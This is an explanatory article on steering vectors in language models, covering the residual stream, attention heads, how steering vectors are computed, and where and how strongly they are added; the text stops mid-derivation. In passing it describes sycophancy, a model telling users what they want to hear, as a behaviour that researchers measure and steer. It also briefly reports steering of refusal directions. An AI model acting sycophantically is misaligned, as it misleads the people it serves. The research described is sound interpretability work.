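# Steering vectors in neural networks: how they work, how they differ from attention, and whether they are new

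## How a transformer carries information, and what a steering vector is

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a neural network's internal state, while it runs, to change its behavior. The prompt and the model's trained weights stay the same. Most of the work concerns large language models, which produce text one piece at a time. Researchers usually try to change broad properties of that text, such as its sentiment or topic, or whether the model refuses a request.

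Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) give a small example in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*. They gave GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, the opening "I hate you because", and it continued, "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen." Then they ran the model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", recorded its internal numbers for each, and subtracted one set from the other. When they added that difference while GPT-2 processed the original opening, it continued, "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

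One pair of completions can illustrate the effect but is too little evidence to measure it. The result is still odd enough to need explaining, because nobody trained GPT-2 to handle numbers added from outside in the middle of its computation, yet it produced grammatical English with the opposite feeling.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the operation in one line:

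h ← h + αv

Here h is an activation, the list of numbers the network computes for a piece of the input at some layer. The steering vector v is a list of the same length, and the steering strength α is a number that sets how far v moves h. Too small an α has no visible effect, and too large an α makes the text incoherent. Researchers compute v in advance, usually from examples with and without the property they want, and v then stays the same whatever the user types. Turner and colleagues compare such vectors to "virtual bias terms". A bias is a constant that a network layer adds to its result regardless of the input.

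That is the whole operation. Why it has a sensible effect depends on what h is and how the rest of the network uses h.

### Tokens, weights and the residual stream

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In GPT-2, "I hate you because" becomes five tokens, one for each word and one marking the start of the text. A lookup table then turns each token into a vector called its embedding. In GPT-2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, this vector has 1,600 entries.

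The lookup table is part of the model's weights, the numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. Activations are the numbers the model computes from those weights for each input. Fine-tuning, which means further training on new examples, changes the weights. Steering changes only the activations, so removing v restores the original model exactly.

A transformer passes its token embeddings through a stack of blocks (48 in GPT-2-XL). Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which processes each token separately. The MLP expands the token's vector into a larger set of neurons, typically four times the vector's size, applies a non-linear function to each neuron, and projects the result back to the original size.

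What matters most for steering is how these layers pass on their results. A layer does not replace the token's vector with a new one. It adds its output to the vector that is already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream, and at any depth it is just a sum:

residual stream = embedding + everything the attention layers so far have written + everything the MLP layers so far have written

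Each token has its own stream. After the last block, a matrix called the unembedding turns the last token's stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model converts these scores into probabilities, selects the next token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel. Each layer reads from it through one linear map and writes to it through another, and the stream itself does no processing. Their experiments used toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs, so their findings about particular heads may not carry over to large models. Large models do have the same additive structure, because engineers build it into transformers.

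Steering adds αv to the stream just as every layer adds its output, so later layers receive αv in the same form as the output of an earlier layer. The vector also tends to persist, because information stays in the stream until a later layer removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw only hints of such removal, in some neurons and heads that appeared to read information in and write its negative back. A vector added at layer 6 can therefore reach layer 40 by remaining in the sum, while the layers in between also respond to it and add their responses to the stream.

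Many signals also have to share the stream's few thousand numbers. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. A vector that strengthens one signal would therefore probably change others too.

### Normalisation

A layer rescales the vector it reads from the stream before using it. The standard operation, layer normalisation, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned gain and offset. In GPT-2 and most later language models, this changes only the layer's copy of the vector, not the stream itself.

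Elhage and colleagues leave normalisation out of their analysis because it can be folded into the neighbouring weights, apart from a scale factor that varies with the input. That scale factor matters for steering. Normalisation brings every vector to the same length before the gain and offset apply (in GPT-2-XL, the square root of 1,600, which is 40). A long steering vector therefore cannot make the layer's input any longer, and instead takes up a larger share of the fixed length. Adding the vector leaves the original content of the stream intact, but the next layer receives that content scaled down. For example, if αv is ten times as long as h and at right angles to it, the original content reaches the next layer at about a tenth of its usual size.

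### One attention head

The attention layer is the only place where one token's stream can influence another's. It consists of several attention heads that run in parallel, each with its own four weight matrices: W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. Write xᵢ for the normalised stream at position i. The head computes a query for the position it is updating and a key for every position it can see, which in a model of this kind means position i and everything before it:

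qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ

kⱼ = W_K xⱼ

The query is, roughly, a description of what would be useful at position i, and the key a description of what position j has to offer. Their dot product measures the match, and the result is a score:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

where d is the length of the query and key vectors, often 64 or 128. The division comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer. Its authors suspected that dot products of long vectors grow large and push the next step into a region where training gets almost no signal.

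That next step is the softmax, which turns scores into shares that sum to one:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

These shares are called attention weights, although they are activations computed for each input, not trained parameters. For example, if the scores were 2 for "hate", 1 for "you" and 0 for "because", and we ignored the other positions, the attention weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same amount to all three scores would leave the weights unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

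Finally, the head passes every visible position through W_V, which gives that position's value vector, mixes the values according to the attention weights, and sends the mixture through the output projection W_O:

outputᵢ = W_O Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ

The model adds this output to the residual stream at position i, along with the outputs of all the other heads in the layer.

Elhage and colleagues point out that the four matrices work as two pairs. W_Q and W_K affect the result only through their product, which determines the scores and therefore which positions the head attends to. This pair is called the query-key circuit, or QK circuit. W_V and W_O likewise act as a single matrix, the output-value circuit, or OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from those positions. This split has since become a standard way to describe transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based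 Language Models* (2024) uses it to explain how heads read from and write to the stream.

The two sides are separate enough to cause visible mistakes. In a one-layer model, a head that looks back from "in" or "at" to an earlier "keep" can raise the probability of both "mind" and "bay", which helps the model predict "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". But what the head copies from "keep" doesn't depend on which word it is looking back from, so it also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors.

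They also suggest imagining that we run the model once, save its attention weights, and run it again with those weights frozen. In the second run, each head's output is a linear function of its input, a weighted sum. Apart from normalisation, a head's only non-linearity is in how it computes attention weights from queries and keys.

### Directions, and the hypothesis behind steering

The activation space is the set of all values h could take at a given layer. In GPT-2-XL this space has 1,600 dimensions, and a token's activation is one point in it. A steering vector has a direction in this space and a length. The dot product of an activation with a direction measures how far the activation already lies along that direction, and steering moves it further.

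The architecture gives no reason to expect each of the 1,600 coordinates to stand for something on its own. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, and get a model with identical behaviour. If the stream represents concepts, the natural candidates are directions, which usually involve all the coordinates.

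The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that many of the concepts a network uses correspond to directions in its activation space. If "loving as opposed to hateful" is a direction, then adding it should make the output more loving whatever else the sentence is about, as seems to happen in the GPT-2 example. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

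*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives two decent reasons to expect networks to represent features roughly as directions. First, networks consist largely of linear maps, which handle directions with little distortion. Second, normalisation repeatedly removes the vectors' length, so information is more likely to survive if it is stored in their direction. The same paper calls the strong claim, that all features are clean linear directions, "almost certainly false".

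Lee and colleagues list counterexamples from studies in which language models represent the days of the week on a circle and the numbers used in addition on a spiral. A single straight vector cannot lead all the way round a circle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), a paper about one tool for finding directions, reports that moving activations along such a curve, starting from typical positions such as the centre of the "Wednesday" tokens, changed the model's behaviour accordingly.

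Lee and colleagues object that the weaker claim, that *some* features are linear, cannot be refuted, because any counterexample can be dismissed as not one of the "some". They want each claim tied to a particular model, layer, concept and set of test data. In one of their cases, the result depended on the choice of concept. Researchers had trained a small transformer on records of Othello games and then tried to read the state of the board from its activations with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to find a direction. Probes for black against white discs were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, while probes for "mine" against "yours" on the same model reached 99 per cent.

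Lee and colleagues also point out that a probe can read a concept along a direction that the model may not use to produce its output. Only an intervention, such as steering, can test whether the model uses it. The mathematical results cover only the last layer before the unembedding, while experimenters keep finding that steering works best in the middle of the network. Why the middle is more linear remains an open problem.

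*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) qualifies the hypothesis but also gives it some support. It examines how Qwen, a family of language models from Alibaba, determines which of two numbers is larger. The numbers lie on a curved surface in activation space, yet the representation that the model causally relies on to compare them is linear. A model can apparently store information in a curved form and still use it linearly. It seems sensible to treat a direction as an approximation that works for some concepts and tasks over some range, and to test each steering vector by experiment.

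Three questions remain about h ← h + αv. The first is how steering works in practice, including where a good v comes from, what happens to it once it is in the stream, and how reliably it changes behaviour. The second is how steering differs from attention, given that every attention head also ends by adding a vector to the residual stream. The third is what is new about steering. Turner and colleagues cite earlier researchers who made generated faces smile by adding a vector inside an image model, and some critics think interpretability researchers have rediscovered an older technique under a new name.

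## Computing a steering vector

Most methods compute v by comparing the network's activations on text that has some property with its activations on text that lacks it. They differ in how many examples they use, which tokens' activations they use, and how they turn the two groups of activations into a single direction. A smaller number of methods find v by gradient descent, the same procedure that trains a network's weights.

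### One pair of prompts

Activation Addition, used in the "Love" and "Hate" example, is the simplest method. Turner and colleagues choose one prompt with the property and one without it, and pad the shorter prompt on the right until both have the same number of tokens. They run the model on each prompt, record the residual stream as it enters a chosen layer, and subtract one recording from the other, which gives one vector for each token position. They multiply these vectors by the steering strength and add them to the residual stream of the user's prompt, starting at a chosen position, and the model then runs as usual. Computing the vectors takes two runs of the model and no training, so new ideas are quick to test.

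The negative prompt is important because the activations for "Love" alone reflect everything GPT-2 computes about a one-word text with a capital letter, most of which has nothing to do with love. "Hate" shares many of those features, so subtracting its activations removes them. Turner and colleagues also made a wedding vector by subtracting the activations for an empty prompt from those for "weddings", which probably leaves more unrelated features in the vector.

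The subtraction gets messier with longer prompts. One of their pairs is "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". The words "do not" push the rest of the negative prompt two places to the right. If every word is one token, the second vector in the list is "talk" minus "do", the third is "about" minus "not", and the fourth is "weddings" minus "talk". GPT-2 did start writing about weddings when they added this list, although both prompts mention weddings. We can't tell from a single pair which of these differences was responsible.

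### Averaging over many pairs

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, replaced the single pair with hundreds. Each of their pairs consists of one multiple-choice question printed twice. One copy ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, and the other ends with the letter of the opposite answer. In one question, for example, the model learns that its developers want it to use more slang, and it can consent (A) or refuse (B). Panickssery and colleagues record the residual stream at the answer letter and average the differences over all n questions:

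v = (1/n) Σ [h(question, answer with the behaviour) − h(question, answer without it)]

The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so this is a difference of means.

A single letter can stand for a behaviour such as sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, because the model has already processed the question and both options by the time it reaches the letter. Panickssery and colleagues checked this by letting the model continue writing after each letter. It typically went on to justify the answer that the letter stood for.

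Using many pairs reduces the noise in the steering vector. Anything that varies at random from pair to pair shrinks in the average in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs. With 400 pairs, the random part is a twentieth as large as it is in a single pair.

An example in two dimensions shows what the recipe does. Suppose a network had only two numbers per token, and that two positive examples gave the activations (4,1) and (6,3), while two negative examples gave (1,2) and (3,0). Then:

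mean of the positive activations = (5,2)

mean of the negative activations = (2,1)

v = (5,2) − (2,1) = (3,1)

Adding v with a steering strength of 1 moves the negative activations to (4,3) and (6,1). Their centre now matches that of the positive group, but neither point coincides with a positive activation. The steered points still slope downwards from left to right, while the positive points slope upwards, because adding a difference of means moves the whole group without changing its shape.

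We can also pair the positive and negative examples in any way without changing the average difference. For example, the differences (4,1) − (1,2) = (3,−1) and (6,3) − (3,0) = (3,3) average to (3,1). If we swap the negative examples, the differences become (1,1) and (5,1), which also average to (3,1). Careful pairing is still useful because it keeps the two sets alike in everything except the property of interest.

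### What else ends up in the vector

A difference of means contains *every* average difference between the two sets of examples, including ones that the researcher never intended.

Suppose the first coordinate in the example tracks politeness and the second tracks the length of the text. Suppose also that the positive examples are longer by one unit on average, perhaps because polite people write longer messages. The vector (3,1) then contains three units of politeness and one of length, and steering with a strength of 2 adds six units of politeness and two of length. Matching the two sets for length would remove the length component. For example, if the positive activations were (4,0) and (6,2), both groups would have an average length of 1, and the vector would be (3,0). Collecting more examples of the same kind would not remove it, because averaging removes only random variation and this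 difference is systematic.

A difference in topic would affect v in the same way. If all the polite examples came from hotel reviews and all the rude ones from football forums, v would also point from football towards hotels. Nobody has labelled the thousands of coordinates in a real model, so researchers can't see the problem by looking at the vector.

The two prompts in each Contrastive Activation Addition pair differ by one token, the answer letter. This controls for other differences in the text, but the letter itself can still affect the vector. Panickssery and colleagues found that they could always separate the activations by whether the letter was "A" or "B", whatever the behaviour. If the answer matching the behaviour were "A" in 80 of 100 questions, the vector would include 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of the full difference between the two letters. If each letter occurred equally often, the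 letter difference would cancel.

They therefore looked for a second separation, between answers with the behaviour and answers without it, as a sign that a dataset had captured what they intended. This separation appeared about a third of the way through the network. For refusal in the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 language model, it appeared quite suddenly between layers 9 and 10.

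### Letting a language model write the contrast

Writing hundreds of matched questions for every new behaviour is slow. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) automates this work for character traits such as sycophancy. Given a trait's name and a short description, a language model writes pairs of opposite instructions, one asking for the trait and one for its absence, along with questions likely to bring the trait out and a guide for scoring the answers.

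The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction. Another model scores the answers, and the pipeline discards those that did not follow their instruction. For each kind of instruction, it averages the activations over all tokens of the remaining answers, then subtracts one mean from the other to get one vector per layer.

A persona vector is a difference of means computed from an automatically generated dataset. Because it is computed from free text the model wrote, it avoids the problem with "A" and "B", but free text can differ in many more ways than a single letter can. Answers written under an instruction to flatter the user may also be longer or contain more exclamation marks, and scoring them for sycophancy doesn't remove those differences.

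### Probes on attention heads

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) wanted to make LLaMA-7B, an earlier Meta model, more truthful. They worked with the outputs of individual attention heads, before the projection W_O sends them into the residual stream. They took their examples from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, which gave them 5,918 pairs, each with a question and either a true or a false answer.

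For each head, they recorded the output at the last token of every pair and trained a linear probe on 80 per cent of the recordings. The probe multiplies the head's output x by a learned direction θ and converts the result into a probability that the answer is true:

p(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ · x))

On the remaining 20 per cent, the probes for many heads did no better than guessing. The best probe, for a head in layer 14, was right 83.3 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues selected the heads with the most accurate probes, 48 of them in their preferred setting, and did not modify the others.

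In most of their experiments, they steered each of those heads along the difference of means and used the probes only to choose the heads. They compared this direction with the probe's direction θ on a score that combines truthfulness with informativeness. LLaMA-7B scored 30.5 per cent without steering, 31.2 with random directions, 34.8 with the probe directions and 42.3 with the difference of means.

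The step itself is:

x ← x + ασu

where u is the chosen direction and σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it, so α counts standard deviations. After W_O, the additions in one layer sum to a single constant vector in the residual stream. Li and colleagues point out that one could store it permanently in the layer's bias.

The two-dimensional example suggests why the direction that a classifier learns would be worse for steering. A classifier only has to find a boundary between the groups, while a steering vector should move activations to values that are normal for the model. If we add the coordinates of each activation, both negative ones give 3 and the positive ones give 5 and 9, so the direction (1,1) separates the groups, with the widest possible gap. A probe of this kind ends up pointing along (1,1) if it is trained for long enough with no penalty on large weights.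 But adding multiples of (1,1) moves the centre of the negative group from (2,1) through (3,2) and (4,3) to (5,4), so it never reaches the positive centre (5,2).

The ranking is different for classification. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Marks and Tegmark used the difference of means to classify statements as true or false. It did worse than a logistic regression probe on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and about as well on the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions.

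Accidental differences can mislead probes just as easily. According to the same paper, Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes for truth failed on negated sentences. Marks and Tegmark suggested that such probes may have learned features that only correlate with truth in the training data.

### The first principal component

In a 2023 paper, Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced the term "representation engineering" for methods that find and control concepts such as honesty inside a model. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) summarises their standard method. It starts with pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept and records the model's activations for each prompt, by default at the last token. For every layer, it subtracts one activation in each pair from the other and runs principal component analysis (PCA) on the differences. The first principal component,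 the direction along which the differences vary most, becomes the steering vector for that layer.

If all the pairs differ mainly in the intended concept, the result should be close to the difference of means. Panickssery and colleagues cite earlier work that found the two to be similar. But they can also differ, as they do for the four activations from before. With the first pairing, the differences were (3,−1) and (3,3). Measured from zero, these spread most along (0.88, 0.47), which is reasonably close to the direction of their average, (3,1). Standard PCA, however, first subtracts that average from each difference, which removes the part we wanted. That leaves (0,−2) and (0,2), so the first component is (0,1).

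One way to avoid this is to reverse the sign of a random half of the differences beforehand, so that they average roughly zero. The result still depends on how researchers pair the examples. PCA also gives a line without determining which end is positive, so they need labelled examples to orient it.

The same four activations therefore give quite different vectors:

| Recipe | Direction | Angle to the first axis |
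|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (3,1) | 18° |
| Probe with the widest gap | (1,1) | 45° |
| First principal component of the differences, measured from zero | (0.88, 0.47) | 28° |
| First principal component of the differences, after centring | (0,1) | 90° |

Using only two examples per group exaggerates the disagreement between the recipes. Hundreds of examples would make each recipe's result more stable, but the recipes would still disagree because each computes a different property of the data.

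### Searching by gradient descent

A researcher can also specify the desired output and search for a vector that produces it. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, did this for individual sentences. They used the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 768 numbers per token, and kept its weights frozen. For each target sentence they started from a random vector v, added it inside the model, and calculated how probable the model now found the sentence. Gradient descent then adjusted v, and only v, to raise that probability:

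v = argmax Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁, v)

Here xₜ is the t-th token of the sentence. They then had GPT-2 generate text from only a start marker and the finished vector.

With the vectors added in the middle of the network, GPT-2 reproduced sentences of up to 128 tokens almost perfectly, scoring over 99 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences that runs from 0 to 100. This is impressive, but 768 numbers can hold far more information than one sentence does, so the result alone doesn't show that GPT-2 already had a direction for each sentence, as Subramani and colleagues had hypothesized. Based on further tests, they argue that the vectors use what GPT-2 has learned and do not merely store the text.

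Subramani and colleagues also used subtraction to get a vector for a concept from vectors that each encode one sentence. They found vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, and took the difference between the two averages. Adding twice this difference to the vector for "the taste is excellent!" produced "the taste is unpleasant." Adding one and a half times the difference made GPT-2 repeat over and over that the taste was bitter.

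Later methods train a concept vector directly. One option is to keep the next-token objective but sum it over many example responses, so that no single sentence determines v. Another is to use preferences. For each prompt there is a response y⁺ with the desired behaviour and a response y⁻ without it, and training increases the difference

log p(y⁺ | prompt, v) − log p(y⁻ | prompt, v)

*Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains v in both directions at once, so that adding it favours y⁺ and subtracting it favours y⁻.

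Training has the advantage of selecting v for its effect on the output. A difference of means only describes how activations differ, so researchers have to test afterwards whether adding it changes the output. But training needs gradients through the model, which makes it slower than recording activations. There is also less justification for interpreting a trained vector, because gradient descent can produce any direction that lowers the loss, including one along which ordinary activations never move.

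### From a vector to text and back

Akar's own method includes a search for text to add to the model's input. Akar first computes an ordinary difference of means from German questions and answers and their English counterparts. Akar then adds this vector at the formatting tokens between the user's message and the model's reply, at four layers, and records the resulting activations. Next, a search program looks for a string of 20 tokens that, when appended to the user's message without steering, brings the activations at those formatting tokens as close as possible to the recorded ones. In each of 250 rounds, the program uses gradients to propose replacement tokens, tests a batch of variants and keeps the best.

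The vector made Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, answer in German on 90 per cent of 30 English test prompts. The strings that the search found did so on 87 per cent.

Akar then turned the strings back into vectors by subtracting the activations without a string from the activations with it. Activation Addition uses the same subtraction, but here a program chose the text. Steering with the average vector over all 30 strings produced German answers on 80 per cent of the prompts. When Akar instead steered each prompt with the vector from its own string, the rate was only 63 per cent, presumably because a single difference is noisier. Converting the original vector to strings and back loses some of its effect but keeps most of it. So far the method has recreated a vector that Akar already had, not found one for a concept from scratch.

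The thesis also tests the effect of an accidental difference in the original pairs, where the language of the question changed along with the language of the answer. Akar built a second vector with the question always in English, and searched for strings to imitate each vector at a lower steering strength. On Qwen3-1.7B, the rate of German answers was 80 per cent with the original vector and 83 per cent with the new one, a difference of one prompt out of 30. On Gemma-2-2B, it was 53 per cent with both. In this case the flaw in the pairs seems to have done no harm, at least to the one outcome that Akar measured.

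### Whether there is one right vector

Given a dataset, a layer and a token position, the difference of means has exactly one value. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that successful steering with this vector doesn't justify calling it "the honesty direction" or "the refusal direction" of the model, because infinitely many other vectors would have had the same effect. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if different values of it would lead to different observations, and they claim that steering vectors don't meet this condition.

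Their argument uses a linear approximation. For a small change to the activation h, the scores o that the model gives to possible next tokens change in proportion:

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

J is the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each score responds to each coordinate of h. Suppose the scores don't respond to some vector v₀, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then J(v + cv₀) = Jv for any number c, so adding any multiple of v₀ to v doesn't change its effect on the scores.

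In the two-dimensional example, suppose the model's output were simply twice the first coordinate. Then adding (3,1), (3,0) or (3,−5) would raise it by 6. Nobody could tell from the output which of the three was the politeness vector, and an accidental difference in length would do no harm, because nothing later in the network would use the second coordinate.

Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that the network is smooth enough for the linear approximation, that the prompts are varied enough for different degrees of a trait to produce different activations, and that steering has at least some effect on the output. They also assume that the researcher can see and change activations at only one layer.

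These assumptions are mild, but they don't fully establish the conclusion. They don't guarantee that a v₀ with Jv₀ = 0 exists. For that, Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on evidence that large networks respond only weakly to many directions, not that they don't respond at all. J also changes from prompt to prompt. A vector that doesn't affect the answer to a question about cooking might affect the answer to one about tax, and their definition counts two steering vectors as equivalent only if they have the same effect on every prompt. Finally, the approximation holds for small changes, and researchers often steer with large ones.

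Their experiments therefore matter more than the proof. They computed difference-of-means vectors for five traits, including formality and sentiment, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They then added to each vector a random unit vector orthogonal to it, and used automatic classifiers to score how strongly the generated text showed the trait. The scores with and without the random vector differed by about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. Differences below 0.2 are conventionally considered negligible.

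They also compared each difference of means with the first principal component of the activations themselves, rather than of the differences within pairs. The two directions had little in common, with cosine similarities from −0.54 to 0.32 (1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 that they are at right angles). Yet the trait scores differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations.

Two vectors that both had almost no effect would also pass such a test. Venkatesh and Kurapath state that their vectors reliably shifted behaviour, but their tables of effect sizes compare each vector only with its alternatives, not with an unsteered model. In a further test on three sets of prompts, the differences for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7 standard deviations. These values came from the set that resembled the prompts used to compute the vector, not from the sets with a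 new topic or genre, and Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute them to noisy classifiers.

Venkatesh and Kurapath's estimate of how much of the activation space the model ignores is also weak. They recorded activations for 200 prompts and found that only about 60 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions varied noticeably. With one activation per prompt, 200 prompts can cover at most 200 dimensions, so nearly all of the space would have looked unused in any model. Changing activations along a direction in which they rarely vary may also still affect the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't shown that the directions with little variation are the ones the model ignores.

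The next-token scores count against the strong form of their claim. Steering Qwen towards formality moved its scores by a distance of 43.7, and adding an extra vector of the same length as the steering vector moved them by a further 40.9. If the model ignored the extra vector, the second distance would be close to zero.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise instead that replacing v with a random vector of the same length moved the scores further than adding the extra vector did. In Qwen, adding the extra vector moved them 0.67 to 0.73 times as far as the replacement. This is about the ratio to expect from the geometry alone. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost at right angles to v, so replacing v with it changes the activation by about √2 times as much as adding the extra vector does, and 1/√2 is about 0.71. So the extra vectors in Qwen appear to be no more inert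 than any others.

Many different vectors can have about the same effect on a trait, even though they change the rest of the output in different ways. Two other results fit this claim. Subramani and colleagues searched from eight random starting points for each of 64 sentences, and for 63 of the sentences all eight resulting vectors reproduced the text. The eight vectors were close together but not identical, and their average worked nearly as well. Li and colleagues trained a second probe on the same attention head, at right angles to the first probe, and it still recognised true answers better than chance. They concluded that truth occupies a subspace spanning several directions rather than a single line.

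This may be enough for steering. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) suggests that steering may require only finding the right subspace, while editing a particular piece of knowledge requires isolating individual elements within it.

Even a steering vector that works may contain more than the concept it is named after. If adding v makes a model more honest, then v has some component that the model uses when it produces honest text. The rest of v could reflect sentence length, topic, or something that mostly doesn't affect the output. Two research groups can therefore publish very different vectors for honesty without either having made a mistake. To find out whether the vectors do the same thing, the groups would have to compare their effects on the model's output, including output unrelated to honesty.

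## Adding the vector: layer, position and strength

After computing v, researchers must choose the layer, the tokens to add it to, and the steering strength. They usually do this by trying different options on prompts that they keep out of the final test.

### Which layer

Researchers usually add the vector at a layer near the middle of the network. In the first layers, the model has computed little about what the text means, so a direction for something like sycophancy may not exist yet. Near the end, few layers remain to process the change. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) gives this reason for steering a model at layer 40, which left half the network to process the change.

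In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) used Contrastive Activation Addition to look for the best layer for steering each of seven behaviours in four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each behaviour, Raj tried every layer at strengths of 1 and −1 and took the layer where the two results differed most, then tested nine strengths between −2 and 2 in the nine layers around it. The best layers were at or slightly before the middle in the three models with 32 layers (11 to 13 in Llama 2, 12 to 16 in Llama 3.1 and 13 to 15 in Mistral), but after the middle in Qwen2.5, which has 28 layers (17 to 19).

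The best layer can vary more than this. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports that, with a different kind of steering vector, the best layer for refusal was 20 in a Qwen model, 10 in a Llama model and 8 in a Mistral model.

Testing every layer takes many runs, so some researchers look for shortcuts. *TopoSteer* (2026) ranks the layers without any trial steering, using the geometry of the activations already recorded to compute v. *Where to Steer* (2026) trains a small predictor to pick a layer for each prompt instead of looking for one best layer.

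*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) suggests why certain layers work. It measures how much an instruction in the prompt changes the activations at each layer. In 8 of 9 combinations of model and trait, the layer that Chen, Arditi and colleagues had selected for their persona vectors was the last one with a large contribution to this change, or the one right after it. The best place to add a vector may therefore be where the model has just finished making the same change in response to a written instruction, but the evidence is only nine cases from one dataset.

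### Which tokens

A researcher can steer the whole prompt, only its last token, only the tokens that the model generates, or everything. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, compared these options with difference-of-means vectors. For each option, they looked for the smallest strength at which most outputs began to turn into nonsense:

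| Steered tokens | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| All generated tokens | 50 | 80 |
| Prompt and generated tokens | 3 | 3 |

The models tolerated 10 to 16 times as much steering on the last prompt token as on the whole prompt, so a published steering strength means little unless we also know which tokens the researchers steered. However, the values are round numbers, so the search was probably coarse, and each output was at most 32 tokens long.

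Steering every generated token did no more damage than steering one prompt token. This may be because both leave most or all of the prompt intact, so later tokens can still retrieve information from it through attention.

Moving the vector by a single token can also matter. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) describes an attempt to steer a model that writes multiple-choice questions into putting the correct answer at B instead of A. Steering the second-to-last token of the prompt worked considerably better than steering the last one.

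Researchers often choose which token positions to steer based on what they want to change. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) examines a single answer choice, so it steers only the last prompt token, once, before the model produces anything. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) steered every position because they wanted models to keep to a format such as JSON throughout a long answer, and models tend to drift away from their instructions as they write.

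Steering at more token positions doesn't always work better. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) derives conditions under which shifting a few tokens has the same effect on an attention layer as adding words to the prompt. Shifting more tokens by the same amount doesn't necessarily preserve this match better when the input changes.

### How strong

The vector v = (3,1) from the two-dimensional example shows what strength does. Suppose a token has the activation h = (1,3), and we steer with α = 2:

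h + αv = (1,3) + 2·(3,1) = (7,5)

Steering raises the cosine similarity with v from 6/10 = 0.60 for h to 26/(√74 · √10) ≈ 0.96 for the steered activation, which now points in nearly the same direction as v.

Now take a second token with the activation (1,−3). Steering moves both tokens by the same amount, so the distance between them always stays at 6. But the next layer normalises its input, and in many models this step only rescales the vector, so nothing but its direction is left:

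| α | First token | Cosine with v | Second token | Angle between the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1,3) | 0.60 | (1,−3) | 143° |
| 2 | (7,5) | 0.96 | (7,−1) | 44° |
| 10 | (31,13) | 0.997 | (31,7) | 10° |
| 100 | (301,103) | over 0.999 | (301,97) | 1° |

A very large vector obscures a token's own content. At α = 100, the next layer receives nearly the same input for the two tokens, although their activations originally pointed in very different directions.

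Researchers normally stay far below these strengths. Raj measures relative strength as the length of αv divided by the average length of the activations at that layer, which allows comparisons between layers and models. In the example, α = 2 gives a relative strength of 2. Raj fixed relative strength at 0.2 in one set of experiments. In the example, that value would move the first token to (1.6, 3.2) and raise its cosine only from 0.60 to 0.71.

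### A theory of steering strength

Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out how α should affect a model with no attention or MLP layers, which is simple enough to solve by hand. Each context has an embedding h, and a matrix W turns it into a score for every token, so steering changes the scores from Wh to W(h + αv). Every token belongs to exactly one concept, such as lowercase, uppercase or Greek letters, and is more likely to follow a context of its own concept. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also assume that the model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly.

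For each token z, let M(z) be its average log probability after the positive contexts minus its average log probability after the negative ones. From these assumptions it follows that steering with the difference of means multiplies each token's probability by exp(αM(z)) and then rescales the results to sum to one:

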